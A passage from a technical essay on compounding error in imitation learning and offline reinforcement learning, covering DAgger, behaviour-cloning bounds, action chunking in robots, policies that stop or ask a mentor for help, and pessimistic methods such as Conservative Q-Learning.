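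T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

The same formula applies to a row of zeros and ones in which every digit should copy the one before it. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip corrects the row. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29 mistakes. A model that always received the correct previous digit would make one mistake on average. The T²ε bound allows all 100 digits to be wrong, so it is a poor forecast even for a sequence in which errors compound.

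These calculations start from a given error rate, but a learner with good data might never learn such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning needs only one demonstration to solve the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound is tight. They then showed that for any learner, there is a harder task on which its expected shortfall is at least on the order of |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations.

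The learner still faces this limit even if it acts for itself and asks the expert for advice along the way, because in a situation that never came up in training, it doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads. A learner that knows the dynamics can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for this case whose shortfall grows at most as T^1.5 when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

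### Practising recovery

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

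In the kart game, where DAgger collected one new lap per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where a model read words letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue. DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, a mistake changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same.

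The strength of DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. The argument uses a trip on which the learner drives the first few steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most uε to the expected cost, and T such moves turn a trip driven entirely by the expert into one driven entirely by the learner.

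With 100 steps and a 1% error rate again, the extra cost is at most 3 on a wide, empty road where an expert could correct any slip at a cost of 3. On a cliff road, an expert's advice can't help once the car has gone over the edge, so one slip can add a cost at every remaining step. There u can be as large as 100, and the limit goes back up to 100.

DAgger also needs a policy that can learn the right action in every situation the learner gets into, and an expert willing to label those situations. Any wrong labels stay in the data for every later round. An unfinished policy can make mistakes harmlessly in a game, but on a public road someone has to sit beside it and intervene before it crashes, so the data doesn't include the situations that would have followed the mistake.

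### The case against quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain behaviour cloning often avoids quadratic growth without any corrections. Their method minimises the log loss, which is the same as the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers. Suppose the learner chooses from |Π| possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let R be the largest total reward a trip can earn. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

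8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon T does not appear in this formula. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for arriving and δ = 0.05, the learner arrives at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the expert, whether the trip takes 100 decisions or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so the shortfall can grow linearly with T, but not quadratically.

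The older reasoning combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations of T = 100 steps each, and a candidate policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of steps. If the disagreements are scattered, about 1% of trips contain one, so the demonstrations should include about ten such trips, and training would rule the policy out. If the disagreements are instead concentrated in 1 trip in 10,000, with every step wrong, the demonstrations will probably include no such trip. But these trips add only 0.01 to the average loss per trip, while the older bound of T²ε allows 1.

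Foster and colleagues therefore count the trips that contain any disagreement. The learner and the expert follow the same route until they first disagree, so the probability that a trip contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them drives. The expert's recordings are then enough to estimate that probability, and no extra factor of T appears.

This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose policies may have a separate rule for every time step. Learning the rule for step 5 doesn't help such a policy at step 6, so ln|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. Practical systems nearly always use one network for all steps. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for policies of this kind, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on their guarantee for every problem.

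The other assumptions are harder to meet. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², with or without corrections. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy. When it can't, performance under the log loss gets worse as the horizon grows, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). This probably explains part of the trouble in the kart game, since a weighted sum of pixel colours can hardly reproduce a human's steering. The same problem could also arise in real driving, where a person may react to things the policy's input leaves out, such as a siren or something seen in the mirror ten seconds ago.

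Foster and colleagues designed experiments that mostly met the assumptions. The experts were neural networks, and each learner was a network of the same shape with newly initialized weights. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and in the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert was about the same at every horizon in Walker2d. In Beamrider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

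In two other tasks, the shortfall grew with sequence length, slightly in a grid game where a car avoids obstacles and clearly in a task that required closing a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer, and the size of the expert networks' weights is consistent with that explanation. Even if this explanation is correct, someone relying on the bracket-closing model still gets worse performance on longer sequences.

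They do expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons other than the horizon. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to fix at the next step. Behaviour cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the hard action, while DAgger learns the fix from a few.

### When actions are continuous

Counting how often a learner disagrees with the expert makes sense when the choice is between left and right. But a steering angle can take any value, so a learner will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner can get very close to the right value everywhere and still be wrong 100% of the time by a strict count. It then matters whether these tiny differences shrink or grow over later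 decisions.

When a lorry pulls a trailer forwards, the trailer straightens out by itself after a nudge. Control engineers call such a system stable. In reverse, the system is unstable, because a small angle between lorry and trailer grows until the driver corrects it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitating an expert can be unsafe even in a system that is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. For policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of added noise, they construct tasks on which the error over T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

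The demonstrations fit two different systems, and a response that steadies one destabilises the other. In a simplified version, a single number x is the distance from a target. At each step the system multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds the policy's action. The expert stays exactly on target, so the recordings are the same for either sign. Near the target, a smooth policy's action is roughly k times x for some fixed k. If k is −1.1, the policy cancels the error in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. If k is 0, the error grows by 10% a step in both, so an error of 1 mm becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps.

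This simplified system is unstable when left alone. The system in the proof has two or more dimensions and would settle if the policy did nothing, but such a policy would fail to copy the expert. In a simulation of that system, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error when it controlled the system rose. A developer who checked only the held-out error would have kept training. Random actions did better in the long run than any learned policy.

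For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth on the order of 2^T, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. These are worst cases, built to be hard, and they give little evidence of how often real robots run into them. In the stable case, a learner that knows the dynamics can avoid exponential growth by restricting itself to policies that keep the system steady. Demonstrations that cover the area around the expert's route, for instance because the expert's actions include some random variation, also prevent it. A policy with memory can too. In the simplified example, it could watch x for one step and work out the sign.

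How often a robot fails also depends on the controller that carries out its policy's commands. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose policy sets target positions and whose movement is handled by a simple motor controller. The theoretical limit on failures is tightest for a soft, heavily damped controller and loosest for a stiff one with little damping. Two robots with the same error on recordings can therefore fail at different rates.

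### Robots that act without looking

Most modern imitation policies for robots predict a chunk of actions from one camera image and carry out several of them before taking another image. Robots usually perform better this way, which is surprising because they cannot correct themselves between images. Compounding error is a common explanation. A robot that carries out 10 actions at a time makes only 10 decisions in 100 steps, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

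Two studies from August 2026 suggest that this explanation is at most partly right. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an image from some steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policy did as well as chunking or better. Since it makes a decision at every step, its success cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking does reduce compounding error, but so does using old images, probably because they predate the policy's latest mistakes. Old images also predicted the human's actions better, and the image from ten steps before predicted them best, which suggests that people act on what they saw a moment ago.

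Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested compounding more directly on a simulated robot that screws a leg onto a table. The demonstrations came from a program whose actions depended only on observations available to the policy. With 100 demonstrations, the policy worked best when it carried out four actions between observations, which they take as a sign of compounding error. With 200 or more, it worked best with a new observation after every action.

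They then gave the expert some human habits, such as pauses of a hidden length, and carrying out several actions at a time became useful again. The policy received only the last two images, which didn't show how long it had been pausing, so it sometimes hovered over the leg indefinitely. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed many missed insertions but not the hovering. The hovering was caused by missing memory, although a robot that hovers until time runs out may look like it is suffering from compounding error.

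More memory helped on real robots. In one task, a robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle.

| Images the policy received | Success with 2 actions at a time | Success with 8 actions at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but a second task, slipping paper into a tight bag, showed the same pattern. With enough memory, the robots did best when they looked often. Compounding error therefore seems to be a smaller problem than many researchers assumed for policies with plenty of demonstrations, at least in table-top tasks where the robot can usually try again.

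An October study, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026), provides contrary evidence. Goyal added a small error to one of a robot's actions, about as large as the policy's usual errors, and measured whether the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs grew. Across twelve simulated tasks, most situations gave no clear result when the robot continued without new observations. In the rest, the gap grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy observe again after every action rarely turned a growing gap into a clearly shrinking one.

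The gap usually grew fastest in the first few steps, so a short measurement overstates later growth. A growing gap also doesn't always lead to failure, since a gripper that is a centimetre off may still pick up a can. Goyal's results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues if most errors grow a little and few grow enough to spoil the task. But Goyal's results count against the assumption that a robot's surroundings, or its own policy, will generally keep small mistakes from growing.

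### Where compounding is a real danger

Foster and colleagues' guarantee still applies when mistakes cannot be undone, but it can be too weak to be reassuring, even though its limit on the expected loss does not grow with the horizon. That limit is proportional to R, the difference between the best and the worst trip. In the earlier example, R was 1 and the limit was 0.014. If the worst trip is a fatal crash that counts as much as 1,000 late arrivals, the limit becomes 14 late arrivals per trip.

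Changed dynamics can endanger even a policy that copies the expert perfectly. The proof that recordings are enough assumes that the learner and the expert follow the same route until they disagree. On the icy road in the earlier example, a car can steer exactly as the expert did and still slide out of the lane. It is then in situations that no demonstration covers, so its error rate on the recordings doesn't limit its later errors. *Learning When to Stop* addresses this case with a policy that can abstain partway through a task.

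Early mistakes can also compound when a policy responds smoothly, in systems where small errors grow, such as a lorry reversing with a trailer. In these systems, a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence that the policy will drive safely, and more recordings of flawless driving may add little. Recordings in which the driver starts from a bad angle and recovers would help more.

A delivery robot on a wide, flat pavement may face none of these dangers. If it has learned from thousands of trips in the same conditions and can stop and turn round after a wrong move, premise 5 adds little to the case for caution, although the risk of a single collision could still justify caution.

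In many systems, errors will grow only some of the time, so it would help to know when. Goyal trained a predictor to recognise when an error would grow if the robot carried on without new observations, and found that camera images and joint positions were enough. It was harder to predict whether an error would grow if the policy responded to new observations, because that also depends on what the policy does next.

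## Stopping or asking for help before a mistake compounds

If one mistake can lead to many others, a policy should hand over control before it makes the first. It is hard to recognise that moment without knowing the right action. A policy can stop when other policies that fit the same training data would act differently, or it can ask a mentor when a situation is unlike those the mentor has already handled. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, but neither covers the harm that follows if nobody competent can take over in time.

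### Stopping when rival policies disagree

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang consider a learner with two sets of recordings of the same expert. The recordings from the training environment show each situation and the expert's action, but those from a new environment, where the dynamics may differ in any way, show only the situations. For example, a carmaker might have steering data from its own cars in one city but only dashcam videos from another.

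The learner has to produce a policy and a rule for stopping it. The rule is complete if it rarely stops the policy in the training environment. It is sound if the policy does almost as well as the expert in the new environment, counting only what happens before the stop. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that never stops the policy is complete and one that stops it immediately is sound.

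Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron from single answers to sequences of actions:

1. Find all the candidate policies that match the expert's action in every labelled situation, and choose any one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the unlabelled recordings to choose a small set of rivals from the same candidates.
3. Run the base policy, and stop as soon as any rival would act differently.

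Suppose a car learns from recordings of an expert driving on dry roads and then drives on ice. Every candidate policy brakes into a bend and releases the brake if the car slides sideways by more than a certain angle, but each has a different limit. On dry roads the car never slid by more than 3 degrees and the expert always braked, so any limit above 3 degrees fits the recordings. The expert's limit is 6 degrees, but the base policy's happens to be 20. Videos from icy roads include slides of 8 degrees but don't show whether the expert braked.

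A rival policy with a limit of 3.1 degrees solves the problem. On ice, its action differs from the base policy's as soon as the slide passes 3.1 degrees, so the car hands over control before it brakes in a slide where the expert would have released the brake. On dry roads, the car will rarely hand over control, because the slide never passed 3.1 degrees in the recordings and will rarely do so in use.

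One rival is enough here because it always disagrees first. In general, different rivals disagree first on different trips, but longer trips don't require more rivals. Suppose someone draws 21 candidates at random from the same pool and sets one aside to play the expert. On any given trip, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to depart from the base policy, so the chance that the expert departs before all the other 20 is at most 1 in 21, however long the trip is. A theorem from game theory then implies that there is a way of drawing 20 rivals that works about as well whichever candidate the expert really is.

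Stopping before the first disagreement with the expert is enough for soundness. Until then the two routes are identical, so their costs are too, even on ice.

With a million candidate policies and a million recorded trips from each environment, the theorem guarantees with 95% certainty that the policy stops on at most 1% of trips in the training environment, and that its expected cost before stopping in the new environment exceeds the expert's by at most 7% of the cost of the worst possible trip. These limits allow for up to 700 rivals. They are the same for trips of 100 decisions and of 10,000, provided that one network handles every step and the cost of the worst trip doesn't increase. Under the team's analysis, applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of trips needed by about the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 times as many for 100 steps.

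The expert must also act the same way in the same situation in both environments. A driver who has heard an ice warning may brake early on a road that looks ordinary, which breaks this assumption. A version of the result covers experts whom no candidate matches exactly, but its limits are weaker. If even the best candidate departs from the expert at some point on 1% of trips, the limits on stopping and on extra cost stay on the order of 10%, no matter how much data the learner has.

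### Five simulated tests

The team tested a simplified version in five simulated tasks, with an expert taking over after each stop. The expert had practised in both environments, while the base policy had learned from 30 demonstrations in the training environment. The table shows how much the handovers narrowed the performance gap between the base policy and the expert, as a share of the original gap.

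| Task | Change in the new environment | Episodes with a stop in training environment | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 1.6% | 51% |

These are good results, but they are partly due to the expert, who played the rest of each episode. The guaranteed limit on how often the policy stops applies only in the training environment, and the policy can stop in nearly every episode in a very different environment.

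Choosing the rivals carefully also mattered less than the theory might suggest. In four of the five tasks, a simpler rule that stopped when enough of the trained policies disagreed did about as well. Whether the rivals could disagree at all mattered more. For the walker, rivals trained to disagree with the base policy in the new environment closed 51% of the gap, while retrained copies of the base policy closed 16%.

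### Why survival chances multiply

A policy that survives each step with a probability of 0.999 has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance, it would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Most learning theory aims for an average error that approaches zero, which is reasonable if a learner can make up for its errors later, but not if an error can be a fatal car crash.

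*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures an agent by the product of its chances of surviving each step. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never learns how risky an action was, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

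The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. Formally, reusing the answer lowers the chance of survival by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations.

The paper proves that the task is impossible in general, even with this assumption. For any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems on which the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

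An example with a million steps shows why. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe. The other action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, rising gradually from zero at the section's edges, so local generalisation holds with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each mistake carries little risk, but together they reduce its chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

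### An agent that asks less and less

The mentor's rule in this example is as irregular as 10,000 coin tosses. If the mentor instead follows a rule from a class with finite VC dimension, such as a single cut-off, the agent can succeed as long as the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can succeed even when an adversary chooses the situations freely.

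1. Give every candidate policy a weight, and choose one at random at each step, favouring those with more weight. It proposes an action.
2. If the mentor has not already shown this action in a situation within a set distance, ask the mentor and follow the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
3. At random moments, ask the mentor anyway, and lower the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.

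The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives better rates for this kind of algorithm. If a single number describes each situation and L = 1, then over a million steps the agent makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 3%. Over a trillion steps it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the distance limit is stricter, so each adds at most a millionth and the total is at most about 0.1%.

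The share of steps on which the agent asks also falls, but the speed depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. These are the theoretical limits, again without constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation | Asks over a million steps | Asks over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

Each answer from the mentor helps only with similar inputs, so the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten numbers describe each input, the upper limit on how often the agent asks for help falls to 10% of steps only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded demonstrations at the start, so that the mentor would not have to cover everything.

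The 2025 paper also addresses compounding mistakes directly. The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it does not penalise an agent for reaching a situation the mentor would never have reached. Suppose one door leads to a high reward forever and another to a low reward forever, with no way back. An agent that chooses the wrong door loses almost all the reward it could have had, even if it acts perfectly from then on. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent cannot tell which door to choose.

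Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm also works in this setting. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the agent's expected total over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the limit on its total added risk. An added risk of 0.1% over 10,000 steps lowers the expected total by at most about 10 points out of a possible 10,000. The factor of T allows for an early mistake that eliminates the reward from every later step. The average loss per step still approaches zero, because the total added risk does.

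### Robots that ask

Robot designers often use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 planner that computes a set of plausible next actions. The robot proceeds if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

A guarantee for single steps is too weak for a whole route. If a set contains the right action 90% of the time and a route has six independent steps, all six sets contain the right action only 53% of the time. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) therefore sets the threshold using the worst step of each recorded route. If new routes resemble the recorded ones, the sets contain the right action at every step of a route with the chosen probability.

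This approach was tested on a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings. When the set was too large, the simulator supplied the correct move.

| How often the agent asked | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Never | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

Help clearly works, but gaining the last 7.7 percentage points required more than twice as many requests. The helper also made no mistakes, and asking it carried no penalty. In buildings that the agent had not seen in training, the guarantee for whole routes usually failed. The share of fully covered routes was below the target in all but one of the reported combinations of agent and dataset.

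A robot can also ask for the wrong kind of help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot arm that distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task it cannot do. It predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, and a language model compares them with the instruction. If several outcomes seem plausible, the robot asks a clarifying question. If none does, it asks a person to take the controls and later trains on the correction.

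In one test, the arm had to put a cup into one of two bins after an ambiguous instruction such as "move the cup to a bin". An earlier method without calibration succeeded in 50% of 20 trials and did the wrong thing in 40%. The new method succeeded in 65%, did the wrong thing in 10% and correctly asked for physical help in the rest. After training on the corrections, it succeeded in 80% but did the wrong thing in 20%, because it no longer declined any trials. The increase in errors is only two trials, but it is a reason to check whether a robot that learns from help also becomes too confident.

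People had to intervene for about 6% of the steps in this task, compared with 16% for a robot that asked for help whenever several trained policies disagreed. Such disagreement can be harmless, since there may be several good ways to grasp a cup. The simplest version of SeqRejectron would also stop in these cases. Another version, for experts who act partly at random, adds up the differences between policies and stops only when the total passes a limit.

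### When help comes late or the situation only looks familiar

SeqRejectron does not account for the danger of stopping. In the icy-road example, the car hands over while it is sliding. Suppose that handing over leads to a crash 2% of the time, that carrying on has a 10% chance of being the wrong action, and that a wrong action leads to a crash 10% of the time. Carrying on is half as risky, with a 1% chance of a crash, but the algorithm still stops.

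Soundness does not reveal this problem because it ignores penalties after the stop. *Learning When to Stop* also gives a guarantee for the whole trip, but the guarantee assumes an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty. Timing mattered even in simulation, where handing over late did worse than never handing over in one version of the Space Invaders test.

The mentor model has a similar gap, because in it the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. The guarantee also only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

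Real helpers are often busy or unsure what to do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the robot's photographs of objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never sent alerts. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it sent alerts according to a policy that had learned from past missions when the robot was likely to stay stuck and when a person's help was likely to be useful.

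| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |

The learned policy asked for help less often and achieved more, and people reported a lower workload. Yet more than a third of its alerts still led to no useful help. A robot that depends on getting an answer would need a safe way to wait or a fallback when none comes.

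The hardest case for both approaches is a situation that wrongly seems familiar. Suppose spots on an X-ray become much more dangerous above 3 mm. An agent that has asked about a 3 mm spot and judges similarity by size alone will reuse the answer for a 3.1 mm spot. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better measure would treat these two spots as very different. They also acknowledge that their algorithm has to compute distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. For example, Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud changed the output of some satellite-image encoders fairly little. An agent that measured distance with those encoders might not ask for help with cloudy images.

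SeqRejectron doesn't need a measure of distance, but its rivals can agree when they shouldn't. When the team shoved the simulated walker once at the start of an episode, the situations that followed resembled its training data, and the handovers closed none of the gap.

An agent that measures distance can at least use a stricter limit, so that fewer situations count as familiar. But if ten numbers describe each situation, halving the limit means the mentor may have to cover 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many neighbourhoods.

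## Optimism, pessimism and admitted ignorance in learning from experience

Many systems keep learning from data that their own outputs helped produce. An early mistake can distort what such a system learns later, which is another way one error can cause others (premise 5). Caution prevents some of these mistakes, but a system that avoids every action it predicts will go badly may never collect the data that would show a prediction was wrong.

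### How a mistake reaches the training data

In self-training, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. Suppose a tumour detector gives a patch an 80% probability of being normal. If the patch enters the training set as "normal", training pushes that probability towards 100%, although no pathologist has looked at the tissue.

Developers usually keep only the confident labels, a form of abstention that works if those labels are mostly right. This filtering would probably have helped little with the overconfident neural classifier that Zheng and colleagues tested. A second model trained on that classifier's labels would learn to classify more than a third of tumours as healthy tissue.

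Decisions can also determine which outcomes are observed. A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) describe the same problem in hiring and in medicine, where a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

A lender that learns only from the loans it makes tends to correct overly optimistic estimates of risk but keep overly pessimistic ones. Suppose 10% of self-employed applicants default, and the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 20%. If its model starts with an estimate of 5%, the lender makes the loans, sees more defaults than it expected and raises the estimate. If the model starts with 30%, the lender rejects them all and never sees the repayments that would lower the estimate.

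Statisticians can partly correct for missing outcomes. If doctors test one in five older patients, each tested patient can count as five. Ulichney and Coston combine such weights with a correction for covariate shift. They tried the combined method on intensive-care records from several US hospitals, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the right answer. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated a model's error at every target hospital, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on patients' characteristics. The combined method had the least bias at the hospitals whose patients differed from the training hospital's.

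The weights only work if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. A lender that rejects all self-employed applicants, for example, has no outcomes for them to reweight. The method also becomes biased if doctors order tests based on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks.

The third route occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions work best. Many methods estimate a Q-value for each action, meaning the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. They don't wait to see how a whole trip turns out. After each step, they move the estimate towards

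reward + γ × (highest estimated Q-value in the next situation),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An error in one estimate therefore becomes training data for the estimates of earlier situations.

### The best of many noisy estimates

Taking the highest of several noisy estimates systematically overestimates the true value. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With 100 actions, it averages about 2.5.

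The error builds up from the last step back to the first. If a task has ten steps, each with ten worthless actions, the estimated value of the last step is about 1.5. Each earlier estimate includes the error from the step after it and adds its own, so the estimated value of the first step is about 15.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) describe a spurious correlation between the choice of an action and its estimated value, which arises because the same random errors influence both. The noise in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a poor action is most likely to look like the best one when it has few observations.

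A system that overrates an action with a reward near 0 will usually lower its estimate if it can try the action and receive the reward. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow this check, because the system has to learn a policy from fixed records, such as records of past sepsis treatments, without trying anything itself.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far Q-values can overestimate a learned policy's value for a simulated one-legged robot. A common safeguard is to train two sets of Q-values and use the lower estimate. On one dataset, this overestimated the policy's value by about 26 trillion points. Using the lowest of 20 estimates still overestimated it by 885,000.

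### Subtracting a penalty

Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate and then choose the action with the highest result. For a sequence of decisions, their method works backwards from the last step. The following example has a single decision and a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of times someone has tried the option.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 2 |
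| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Penalty | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Pessimistic value | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Optimistic value | 0.63 | 1.61 |

A pessimist, who subtracts this amount, picks A. An optimist, who adds it, picks B, as does someone who compares only the averages. If B's average stayed at 0.90, the pessimist would switch to B once B had ten trials, but no new trials are added to a fixed dataset.

The main theorem of Jin and colleagues assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every action in every situation. The learned policy's expected reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most

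2 × (the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path).

In a single decision, the pessimist chooses the option with the highest pessimistic value, and that option's true value is at least as high as its pessimistic value. The best option's pessimistic value is at most two penalties below its true value, because one penalty is subtracted from the average and the average itself may be too low by up to one more. The chosen option is therefore worth at most two penalties less than the best option.

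If A is truly the better option, the pessimist loses at most 0.06, however little anyone knows about B. If B is better, the limit on the loss is 1.41, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

A pessimistic learner only needs records that cover what a good policy does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees without pessimism need data on every policy the learner might consider, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. This suits records of competent drivers, which seldom show what happens when someone drives badly.

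The condition on the penalty is hard to meet, however. Under the standard bound, the average of n rewards between 0 and 1 can be wrong by more than 1/√n up to 27% of the time, so a developer who wants more certainty has to use a larger penalty. Longer tasks also need far more data. For a class of environments with a simple linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The limit grows as T²/√K, where T is the length of the task and K is the number of recorded trips that cover the best policy well, so a task ten times as long needs 10,000 times as many trips to keep the same limit. They also prove that no method can do much better in such environments, apart from factors that depend on the task's length and the number of features.

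### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting trials doesn't work when no two camera images are the same. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, is Kumar and colleagues' way of being pessimistic without counting. For each recorded situation s, it adds the following term to the ordinary training loss:

α × [ln(sum of e^Q(s,a) over all actions a) − Q(s, recorded action)].

The logarithm is slightly higher than the highest Q-value, so the term is large when some other action looks much better than the recorded one. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

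For example, suppose the recorded drivers all stayed in their lane, and the model values staying in lane at 5 and swerving at 8. The bracket is 8.05 − 5 = 3.05. If training lowers the value of swerving to 4, the bracket falls to 0.31. The ordinary loss keeps the value of staying in lane close to what the records support, but it doesn't keep the value of swerving from falling, because the records contain no swerving.

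Kumar and colleagues prove, for simpler models than deep networks, that a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. In practice, CQL underestimated the one-legged robot's policies by 7 to 43 points on three datasets. The safeguard with two estimates overestimated them by at least 3.7 million points.

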